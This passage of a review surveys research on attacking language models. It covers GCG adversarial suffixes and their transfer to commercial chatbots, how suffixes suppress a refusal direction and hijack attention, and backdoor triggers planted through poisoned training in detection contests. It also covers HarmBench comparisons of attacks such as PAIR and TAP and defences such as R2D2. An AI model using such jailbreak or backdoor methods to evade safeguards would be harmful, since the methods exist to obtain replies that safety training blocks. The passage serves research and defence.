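Zou and colleagues then tried their suffixes on commercial chatbots, whose weights they did not have. The table gives success rates on 388 requests that were not part of the search.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
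| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's best-known success rates, reported in its introduction, are up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM 2 and 2.1% for Claude. A request counted as a success if any of four suffixes worked, the fourth being the other three joined together, so these rates don't measure how well a single suffix transfers. For PaLM 2, the researchers also drew eight replies to each prompt, which gave an attacker up to 32 chances per request. The 2.1% is for Claude 2, while Claude 1 complied with nearly half the requests. The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, giving 87.9% and 53.6% in another passage.

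Even so, a single suffix raised GPT-3.5's rate from 1.8% to 47.4% without any search on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suspected that this was related to Vicuna's training on conversations with ChatGPT. In image recognition, attacks transfer especially well between a model and one trained on its outputs. If this explains the GPT-3.5 result, the high rate is weaker evidence that suffixes transfer between chat models in general.

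In the run with four models, transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the open models kept falling slowly. The search was apparently fitting details of the open models that the commercial models did not share. One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work.

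### Later tests of transfer

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the search with the same sets of open models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. Each suffix was scored by how much it raised the share of harmful replies, so a model's existing compliance with some requests did not count towards the score. Suffixes from the Vicuna and Guanaco models worked to some extent on a few others. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B.

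Those three had all gone through preference training, in which a model is trained on judgements about which of two replies is better. Vicuna and Guanaco had only learned to imitate example replies. Searching on the preference-trained models directly did not produce suffixes that transferred either. Suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Many barely worked on the model they came from. On the 13-billion version, the average increase over three searches was 4 percentage points.

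These results do not contradict the original figures. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and both models are preference-trained. They reject the broader belief that a suffix from one model will work on most others. They also say they have not shown that transferable suffixes don't exist. Their searches stopped after 24 hours, some before finding a suffix that worked. GCG's success on Llama 2 also varies a good deal from study to study.

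One of their comparisons shows that a model can do well on ordinary safety tests and still have little resistance to GCG. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on replies written by the official chat version, and the copy learned to refuse unsafe requests. On five sets of unsafe instructions with no attack, the copy gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% and the official model to none. GCG broke the copy within its first few steps, while the official model remained difficult to break.

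It is less clear whether preference training itself provides that resistance. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran GCG for ten steps on successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after the developers trained the model on example replies, and on 52% after they added preference training, the opposite of what the earlier result would suggest. Ten steps is a very short search, but the comparison follows a single model through its training, which Meade and colleagues could not do with models from different developers.

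In a newer test of transfer from the same paper, Ehghaghi and colleagues used one open model as a surrogate, or stand-in, for Qwen3-8B, whose weights they treated as secret. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests. The surrogate is given as Tulu 3 after preference training in the description of the experiment, but as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, in the results table, graph and discussion. Qwen2.5-0.5B is more likely, since everything that reports the outcome agrees on it. If so, the result is weak evidence about transfer between unrelated models, because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer.

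Ehghaghi and colleagues tested at most 1,280 suffixes per request, compared with 256,000 in a standard run. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, which they take as confirmation that more computation would not have helped, but such a short search can't show what a full one would have found.

### What a suffix does inside the model

A chat model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it in one layer after another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the average for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To remove it from an activation x, they computed

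x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x),

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of one. The product r̂ · x measures how much of x lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts that part.

When they did this at every layer and every token, chat models that had refused nearly all harmful instructions began to comply. When they added r to the activations for harmless instructions, the models refused those as well. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. These results held across 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The evidence is causal because the researchers changed whether the models refused by intervening on the direction. They note that the direction may represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a direction in the same way from the newer models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checks it by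 adding and removing it.

Arditi and colleagues then extended 128 harmful instructions with a single adversarial suffix that worked on the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. With no suffix, or with a random suffix of the same length, the activation at the last token before the reply pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, it looked much like the activation for a harmless instruction.

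The study also offers a likely reason. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information from one token to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but they drew mostly on the suffix when it was present. This part of the work is correlational, covers one suffix on one model, and does not test whether restoring the direction would bring the refusals back. Arditi and colleagues also note an earlier study in which suffixes hardly altered a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be true if a suffix leaves that representation in place but stops it from leading to refusal.

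In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested the role of attention by intervening on it. They ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, optimising each suffix for a single harmful instruction, and then tried the suffixes on 741 instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

For 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Almost every attack failed when they blocked it to the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked it to the opening words of the reply. They then paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instructions and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, which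 made most of the failed attacks succeed. On Gemma 2 at least, this is good causal evidence that the suffix works mainly through those few template tokens.

When Ben-Tov and colleagues started the reply with an affirmative opening themselves and blocked the same path, for most suffixes more than 60% of the attacks still failed. A suffix therefore does more than make the model write "Sure", even though GCG's loss rewards only the opening.

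The template tokens may matter because they come last before the reply, so the model has the whole request available when it processes them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) trained simple classifiers to detect harmful content from a model's activations, and found that the signal was far clearer at the tokens that mark the start of an assistant's reply than at the tokens of the reply itself. Inserting these markers partway through a harmful reply made the signal readable there too. This evidence is correlational, because the model may not use a signal that a classifier can read, but it is consistent with the results from blocking attention.

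### Why some suffixes work on more requests

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. If Y is that output in a given layer, and Yᵢ is the part contributed by an earlier token i, the suffix's score is

D = (Σ Yᵢ · Y) / (Y · Y), with the sum taken over the suffix tokens.

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored at least 1.5 times as high as other additions, including handwritten instructions to cooperate, and the harmful request contributed very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

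Among 350 suffixes, those with higher hijacking scores tended to work on more instructions. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, and doesn't by itself show that hijacking makes a suffix universal. The pattern also appeared among failed attacks, so it isn't simply a side effect of the model complying.

Two further experiments make a causal link more plausible. In one, GCG's loss included a term that rewarded attention from the suffix to the template tokens. The average share of instructions on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5. The small gain on Qwen2.5 suggests that attention is not the whole explanation.

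The other experiment weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template. This cut the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from about 60% to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability dropped by no more than about two points. The evaluation was static, because the attacks came from searches on the unprotected models. An attacker who ran GCG with the weakened links in place might find suffixes that spread their influence over more links.

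Some tokens in a suffix also seem to matter more than others. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separated models' activations into many simpler features and found that certain suffix tokens strongly affected the features linked to refusal. GCG had failed on both of the study's models, but the models were vulnerable to suffixes from an existing collection, which the study used instead.

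### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before the final answer, which puts the answer hundreds of tokens away from the suffix. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a method called TARS to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about whether a request is safe. They judged that searching for suffixes that produce a harmful final answer would take too much computation, so they used GCG to search for suffixes that produce a harmful answer where the reasoning should begin.

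The attacks often disrupted the reasoning without producing a harmful final answer. In some replies, the model wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, closed the reasoning section and then gave a safe answer. In others, it wrote the affirmative opening and then refused, or produced reasoning that never ended or addressed the harmful request. Only 68.7% of its replies under GCG contained the marker that closes the reasoning, compared with 99.9% under PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language.

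The TARS model resisted 92.8% of GCG attacks when the marker was present and 83.8% when it was missing. This is only correlational evidence that broken reasoning makes a model less safe. The researchers did not break the reasoning separately from the attack, and the suffixes that disrupted the format may also have been the stronger ones. Keeping the format intact is also not enough to stop the attacks. A second model, trained to copy reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1, closed its reasoning in 91.8% of replies, more often than TARS did, but resisted only 82.7% of the attacks in those cases.

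In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) obtained harmful replies to 62.6% of AdvBench requests from a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% from one with a billion, and 4.0% from GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger reasoning model. They attribute the decline to size, but the three models come from different developers and only the largest one reasons. Each search also tested only about 20,000 suffixes, less than a tenth of a standard run. On requests for harmful computer code, GPT-OSS-20B's rate was 12.3%.

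An affirmative opening may be the wrong target for reasoning models. It works on older chat models because the opening largely determines the rest of the reply, but a reasoning model can write "Sure" and still refuse several hundred tokens later. Kim and colleagues suggest targeting the beginning of a chain of reasoning that leads to a harmful answer. Until someone tries such targets, a low success rate for GCG on a reasoning model could mean either that the model is robust or that the search had the wrong target.

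## Looking for planted triggers: two contests with known answers

A tester who finds a string that makes a model misbehave rarely knows what else there was to find, because nobody has a complete list of the model's flaws. Researchers can get round this by adding a flaw themselves. They train the model to produce a chosen output, the target, when the input contains a secret string, the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call such a flaw a backdoor or a trojan. The GPT-2 problems that Carlini and colleagues set also had known solutions, but any string that worked counted as a success. With a planted trigger, a tester can also check whether the search found that trigger or a different string with the same effect.

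*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited entries for a similar test on image models, recommends planted triggers as a basic sanity check but concedes that not all real bugs resemble them.

### The 2023 challenge and its two scores

The Trojan Detection Challenge was part of NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. Its organisers took two models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each to respond to 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives the example of an innocuous sentence about investing one's income, which made the model write a terminal command that tampers with a system file. If software ran the model's output automatically, a user could do damage by typing that sentence.

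Entrants received the weights of the altered and original models, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of those targets. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 and could submit 20 strings per target. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the official contest page, the final phase lasted from 1 to 7 November and allowed five submissions in total. Entrants therefore had little chance to use the official score to improve their strings.

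Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores, which counted equally towards the ranking. Both use BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts that runs from 0 to 1 and usually counts shared words and shared runs of up to four words. The success score compares the model's output for each submitted string with the target. Recall compares the submitted strings with the planted triggers. If Y is the set of planted triggers for a target and X is the set of submitted strings,

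recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over every y in Y and the maximum is over every x in X. Each planted trigger thus gets credit for the submitted string that most resembles it.

Suppose the target is "The teapot is blue" and the organisers planted two triggers, "My neighbour keeps bees on Sundays" and "The museum closes early in winter". For simplicity, let the overlap be the share of a string's six words that also occur in the planted trigger.

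| Submitted string | Model's output | Best overlap with a planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Found by search: "on glaze spout blue lid pot" | The teapot is blue | 1/6 ("on") |
| Found by search: "in kettle blue china cup handle" | The teapot is blue | 1/6 ("in") |
| Random: "He sat on a park bench" | Something else | 1/6 ("on") |
| Random: "Snow fell in several northern hills" | Something else | 1/6 ("in") |

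The search has a perfect success score but a recall of 0.17. The two random sentences have the same recall, even though they fail to produce the target.

The real contest ended in much the same way. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | Success score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal triggers (Wallace and colleagues' method) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
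| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts the recall of random guessing at 0.14, which would make the winning entry slightly better than chance. But the earlier paper gives a range of 0.14 to 0.17 for sentences that resemble the known triggers, and the winning score falls within that range. Straznickas and colleagues, the winning team, state that nobody identified the planted triggers.

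### How the winning team reached its targets

The two GCG rows show that a failed search can be misleading. An auditor who ran only the published code would have concluded that most of the targets could not be produced, although better use of the same algorithm could produce nearly all of them.

One improvement was a different loss. GCG normally adds up the losses of all the target's tokens, but a single unlikely token is enough to send greedy decoding off course. Suppose that one string gives a target's three tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, while another gives each token 0.36. The summed loss is about 3.1 in both cases, yet the first string will almost certainly fail at the last token. Straznickas and colleagues used a function called mellowmax to put more weight on the worst token. For token losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, it is

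(1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ω ℓᵢ)].

This is close to the average loss when ω is small and close to the largest loss when ω is large. The team also tuned GCG's settings, and the average time to force an output fell from 120 seconds to 17 seconds on one graphics processor.

Another improvement was to start from a known trigger for an unrelated target, which sometimes produced the new target within three steps. Suri, another entrant, describes a related effect in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. While GCG searched for one target, the model often produced other planted targets along the way. Training had apparently linked the triggers inside the model, though neither account establishes how. An auditor would not normally have any known triggers to start from.

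### Why a model has so many unintended triggers

An unintended trigger is a string that produces the target although nobody trained the model to respond to it. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in 10⁸⁰ of these produced a given target, there would be about 10¹⁴ triggers, of which the organisers planted ten. The model's behaviour can be checked during training on only a tiny fraction of the rest.

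A search that lowers the loss also does not specifically favour the planted triggers. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from planted triggers in the final model, and it stayed at only about 33% of them. For the rest, swapping one token gave a lower loss. In the model from the contest's development phase, only 5.5% of the known triggers were stable. The final model's higher share is probably because the organisers had trained it to resist standard searches. Both teams tried changing the objective to favour planted triggers, but neither found a version that worked.

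A model can have unintended triggers without having a backdoor. GCG made Vicuna write most of the exact strings that Zou and colleagues chose, although nobody had planted those strings in the model.

Recall is an imperfect measure of coverage, because a paraphrase of a planted trigger could work for the same reason and still score badly if it shares few words with the original. But this is unlikely to explain the 2023 results, because the winning team found in its own comparison that GCG moved away from the planted triggers. Maloyan concludes in a later thesis that recovering triggers is currently unsuitable for auditing models. Experiments on one model with 1.4 billion parameters do not support so broad a conclusion, especially as an entrant in another contest recovered the exact wording of a planted trigger the following year.

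### The 2024 contest on universal backdoors

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the security conference SaTML in which one trigger had to work on every question. The organisers used preference training to make five copies of Llama 2 7B harmless. In a quarter of the training data, they added a secret string to the question as the trigger and reversed the preference, so that the model learned to give harmful replies whenever the string appeared. Each copy had a different trigger.

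Entrants looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens to append to each question. A reward model, a separate model trained to rate safety, scored the replies to a private set of 2,300 questions. Lower scores mean more harmful replies. Twelve teams made valid submissions, and the table gives the average scores for the best three.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
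| No added string | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

The top two entries began by comparing the models. All five came from the same base model, so a token that appeared in only one model's trigger should have an unusual embedding in that model. TML ranked tokens by how much their embeddings differed between models and kept those that stood out in every comparison. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the other. Fifty candidates can form about 300 million strings of five tokens, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary. TML then changed one random token at a time and kept each change that made the replies more harmful.

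Mitka's entry also began with embeddings but put more effort into ordering the tokens. It compared the models' internal representations of each ordering, which took much less computation than generating and scoring replies. Mitka also completed partial English words by hand, helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable. Cod used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best strings so far, along with GCG steps that targeted the openings of harmful replies.

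Mitka recovered the exact trigger for model 4 and all but the final exclamation mark of the trigger for model 5. For model 2, TML matched only a fragment of punctuation from the middle of the trigger, but its string was almost as harmful as the whole trigger.

The results for Model 4 also show why a harmfulness score cannot be used to measure recall. TML's best string for this model shared no token with the planted trigger but scored −7.1, beating the exact trigger, which Mitka recovered and which scored −5.2. Rando and colleagues say TML's was the only submission to outperform a planted trigger, but on their leaderboard the fifth-placed team also did so, scoring −6.0 on the same model.

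On model 1, eight teams found strings that scored below −3.8, none of which resembled the planted trigger. The best reached −7.0, well short of the trigger's −12.0. An auditor with these results would have known the model was unsafe but would have missed the most damaging string.

Mitka's success depended on conditions that an auditor is unlikely to have. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody normally has several copies of a model with different backdoors. They also poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found 5% to be enough. A clean model for comparison does not guarantee success either, since the 2023 entrants had one.

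### Attempts to recover triggers since 2024

Some newer methods look for traces of the training data instead of searching for a string that lowers a loss. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) studies models that have memorised their triggers and responses. One planted trigger was "The books have been translated into 64 languages", and the model would complete it when given "The books". The program first compares a suspect model with a clean one to shortlist likely opening tokens. It then has the suspect model continue from these tokens and looks for long runs of tokens with probabilities near one. Finally, it alters each candidate's text and checks whether the model still gives the same response.

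The method recovered every trigger in its training models and correctly separated six poisoned test models from six clean ones. The shortlist that gave this separation left out some of the planted triggers, but the stronger ones that remained were enough to identify the poisoned models. Bhasin and colleagues warn that the method may do poorly when a trigger works only as a complete sequence, as in the 2023 challenge.

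They then tried to tell planted triggers from entrants' strings on the SaTML models by altering each string and measuring how much the harmfulness score changed. It changed less for the planted triggers. Ranking strings this way placed a planted trigger above an entrant's string in about 90% of comparisons when the alteration was an added phrase such as "Be concise", and in 84% when it was small changes to characters. These figures are rough because there were only five planted triggers. On the other models, the program applies the opposite rule and treats a candidate as a real trigger if an added phrase changes the response. An auditor who does not know what kind of backdoor to expect would not know which rule to apply. The auditor would also need to have the planted trigger among the candidates already.

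Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, observe that several earlier methods for reconstructing triggers had not been shown to find the planted ones. Their search builds a phrase one token at a time and penalises words that naturally suggest the target, because a word like "magnificent" leads a model that labels reviews to answer "positive" even without a backdoor. The search ranked the planted phrase "Tell me seriously" first or second in the two models for which they list three-token results. These were small models with only two possible answers, so the result is little evidence of how the search would perform on chatbots, which can write anything.

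The reverse of the 2023 result can also happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a version of Llama 2 that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a tag containing the word "deployment". The highest-ranked strings were all about deployment, but none set off the behaviour. A test that counted only successful attacks would have scored this search at zero, even though these strings gave an investigator a better clue than an unrelated string that worked would have.

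The task has remained hard with larger models. In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and a smaller warm-up model. According to the organisers' update, as relayed by an entrant in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved the first large model. Nobody fully solved the other two. Kruger (2026) had announced solutions to all three large models in March, in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*.

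False leads can look convincing when the answer is secret. The entrant found that the first model repeatedly wrote an insecure password check when told the year was 2025, but not when told it was 2026. This had nothing to do with the planted trigger. The warm-up model was meant to recite the golden ratio when it saw the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so at any mention of pi. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1* explains how entrants exposed this output without a trigger by exaggerating the difference between the altered and original weights. This method can give an auditor the target output, which the 2023 entrants were given, but the auditor still has to find the trigger.

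Microsoft's scanner "Trigger in the Haystack" does not need to know a backdoor's trigger or target in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it extracts memorised training examples, looks for recurring fragments and ranks them by their effects on the model. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. Recovering triggers has therefore become more practical for backdoors that leave a clear trace, but the problem that the 2023 entrants could not solve remains open.

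### Finding a cause and repairing it

An unintended trigger is enough for some audits. If a model must never write a certain command, any string that produces it proves a failure. The planted trigger matters when the auditor wants to know who could cause the failure and how. An attacker who planted an ordinary sentence will use that sentence, and an innocent user might type it by accident, whereas few people would type a string of unrelated tokens. Suri adds that the exact trigger could help a developer find and remove the poisoned training data.

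Repairs based on individual strings are unreliable for the same reason. The leading teams in 2023 found up to 20 working strings for each target without identifying the planted ones. A developer who trained the model to ignore all 20 could not be sure that the ten planted strings had stopped working. A repair based on the planted trigger may also be too narrow. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off the harmful behaviour, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference.

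A developer can instead target the behaviour without knowing the trigger. One method trains a model to behave safely while another process disturbs its internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites evidence that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, though ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors.

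## Eighteen methods on one benchmark: HarmBench and the trouble with success rates

The organisers of both trojan contests gave every entrant the same models and scored every entry the same way. In 2023, by contrast, each group working on jailbreaks tended to choose its own requests, models and judge. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers, which rarely compared the same methods. They built a common benchmark and used it to run 18 attack methods against 33 models.

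Nearly all of those models date from 2023, so we can learn little from the results about today's chatbots. Researchers still use HarmBench's requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, ran their 2026 experiments on 200 of them, with a different judge.

### Requests and judging

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 110 involve pictures. Of the 400 text behaviours, 200 are short, self-contained requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, and 100 come with background material, such as a paragraph that the model is supposed to rewrite misleadingly. One of the researchers searched Google for answers, spending up to ten minutes on each request, and found them for half of a sample of 20 from AdvBench and for none of a sample of 20 with background material. Mazeika and colleagues also counted only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 500 requests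 after removing near-duplicates.

For each behaviour, the attack method supplies one or more finished prompts. The model answers by greedy decoding, up to 512 tokens, and the judge marks each answer as a success or a failure. For most text requests, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that the researchers trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. Any clear attempt at the forbidden task counts as a success, even a program that doesn't run. This separates whether a model complies from how competent it is, but the success rate doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are. For copyrighted text, another program compares the answer with the original and counts only an actual copy as a success.

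The mixture of requests has a large effect on the result. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded for 34.5% of the short requests, 58% of those with background material and 3% of the copyright requests. The overall rate is the weighted average:

(200 × 34.5% + 100 × 58% + 100 × 3%) / 400 = 32.5%.

A benchmark made up entirely of requests with background material would have made the same attack look nearly twice as strong.

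### Attacks written by a language model

Several of the 18 methods need no gradients. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, PAIR, which uses one language model (the attacker) to write prompts for another (the target).

1. The attacker receives the goal, along with general advice and examples, and writes a prompt.
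2. The target answers it.
3. A judge decides whether the answer achieves the goal.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt.

Against a model trained never to describe teapots, PAIR's attacker model might ask for a museum label and, if refused, ask for a conversation between two potters. The target sees each prompt without the earlier attempts. In the standard setting, PAIR runs 30 of these exchanges with up to three attempts in each, so it sends at most 90 prompts, while a standard GCG run scores about 256,000 strings. PAIR works on models whose weights are secret, but it can only find prompts that the attacker model is likely to write.

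*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turns PAIR into a branching search called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of each remaining prompt. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers. If none succeeds, the highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. PAIR is the special case of TAP without branching or discarding.

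Branching accounts for much of TAP's success, while discarding mainly reduces the number of queries. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded for 84% of requests, but for only 48% when the attacker wrote a single variation per round. Without discarding, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the search used nearly twice as many queries.

Mehrotra and colleagues reported success rates on GPT-4 of 90% for TAP and 60% for PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues got 43.0% and 39.3% on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They used different requests and a different judge, and they replaced the commercial models inside some attacks with Mixtral, an open model, to save money. A low success rate for an attack that relies on another model may therefore be due as much to a weak attacker model as to a robust target.

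### No universal attack, and no model that resisted everything

The table gives success rates on the 400 text behaviours for five of the open models. R2D2 is a version of Mistral 7B that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG.

| | No attack | GCG | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP | Human jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 32.5% | 15.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 19.8% | 67.0% | 41.8% | 47.5% | 54.8% | 40.0% |
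| Mistral 7B | 46.3% | 69.8% | 62.7% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.8% | 69.5% | 60.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| R2D2 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 48.0% | 60.8% | 13.6% |

The rates in the other columns need to be compared with the "no attack" column. GCG has almost the same rate on Zephyr as on Mistral 7B, but Zephyr, whose developers had not trained it to refuse, complied with nearly as many requests without an attack. On Llama 2 7B, GCG's rate is less than half as high, but nearly all of those successes are due to the attack. The copyright requests also lower every rate, since a method that failed on them and succeeded on everything else would score 75%.

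The human jailbreaks are a fixed set of templates that people had shared online, and the column gives their average success rate. An attacker could get a higher rate by trying the templates one after another, or could revise them after each refusal, as testers do in live exercises.

Mazeika and colleagues' main finding is that every attack did badly on at least one model and every model did badly against at least one attack. AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, succeeded for 75% of requests on Zephyr and 0.5% on Llama 2 7B. GCG, however, clearly failed only on R2D2, which had been trained to resist it. Among the other open models, it did worst on Llama 2 13B, where it still succeeded for 30% of requests.

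The other half depends on which attacks the researchers could run. No attack exceeded a 5% success rate on Claude 2, but Anthropic's service put filters around the model that the researchers could not remove. They also had no access to the model's weights, so they could use only black-box attacks and suffixes found on other models. The low rates may therefore be due to the filters, the model or the limits of the attacks.

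### Training against a moving pool of strings

Developers had previously trained models on fixed sets of hostile prompts, but a model can learn to refuse those prompts and remain vulnerable to new ones. R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) keeps searching for new attack strings as the model changes. This would normally be too slow, because GCG took about 20 minutes per request on a model with 7 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attack strings and improved them a little at a time.

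At each of 500 training steps, the program picks eight strings from the pool and runs five steps of GCG on them against the current model. It then adjusts the model to lower the sum of two losses:

away loss = −log(1 − p(target | x)), 
toward loss = −log p(refusal | x),

where x is the request with its attack string and the target is the affirmative opening that GCG tries to obtain. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.9, the away loss is 2.3, and at 0.01 it is only 0.01. The toward loss rewards a fixed refusal. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, is there to keep the model useful. Every 50 steps, the program resets a fifth of the pool so that the strings stay varied.

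The run took 16 hours on eight graphics processors, or 128 processor-hours. A fresh 20-minute search for each of the 4,000 strings used in training would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded for 5.9% of requests on R2D2 and 31.8% on Llama 2 7B, previously the more robust kind of model. (Their full results, used in the table above, differ slightly.) But PAIR succeeded for 48.0% on R2D2 and TAP for 60.8%, while each succeeded for only 9.3% on Llama 2 7B. Which of the two models looks safer therefore depends on the attack. TAP's rate on R2D2 was less than six points lower than on Zephyr, which has the same base model. R2D2 also had weak protection against Stochastic Few-Shot, in which a language model writes new prompts after seeing examples of promising ones. That attack succeeded for 62.0% of requests on Zephyr and 43.5% on R2D2.

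GCG's rate on R2D2 is also lower than the rate with no attack. The model complied with 48% of requests with background material when the researchers simply asked, and with 21% when they added a GCG string. This suggests that R2D2 learned, at least in part, to refuse anything containing this kind of string.

The away loss also directly opposes the quantity that GCG optimises. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2, which could mean that no effective string exists or that this loss no longer guides the search to one. A search with a different target might show which explanation is right.

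Training against attacks in ordinary language can have the opposite weakness. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the small model Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on hostile natural-language prompts. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The GCG runs again lasted only ten steps, but a developer who tested the new version only with PAIR would have missed the rise in GCG's success.

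A fair test of adversarial training therefore needs attacks unlike those used in training. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training against several different attacks at once, which seems sensible, but it would still be unclear whether the model could resist a new kind of attack.

R2D2 also lost some general ability. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for the standard chat version of Mistral 7B and 7.3 for Zephyr. Zephyr had an extra stage of preference training, so R2D2's defence may not have caused the whole gap between the two.

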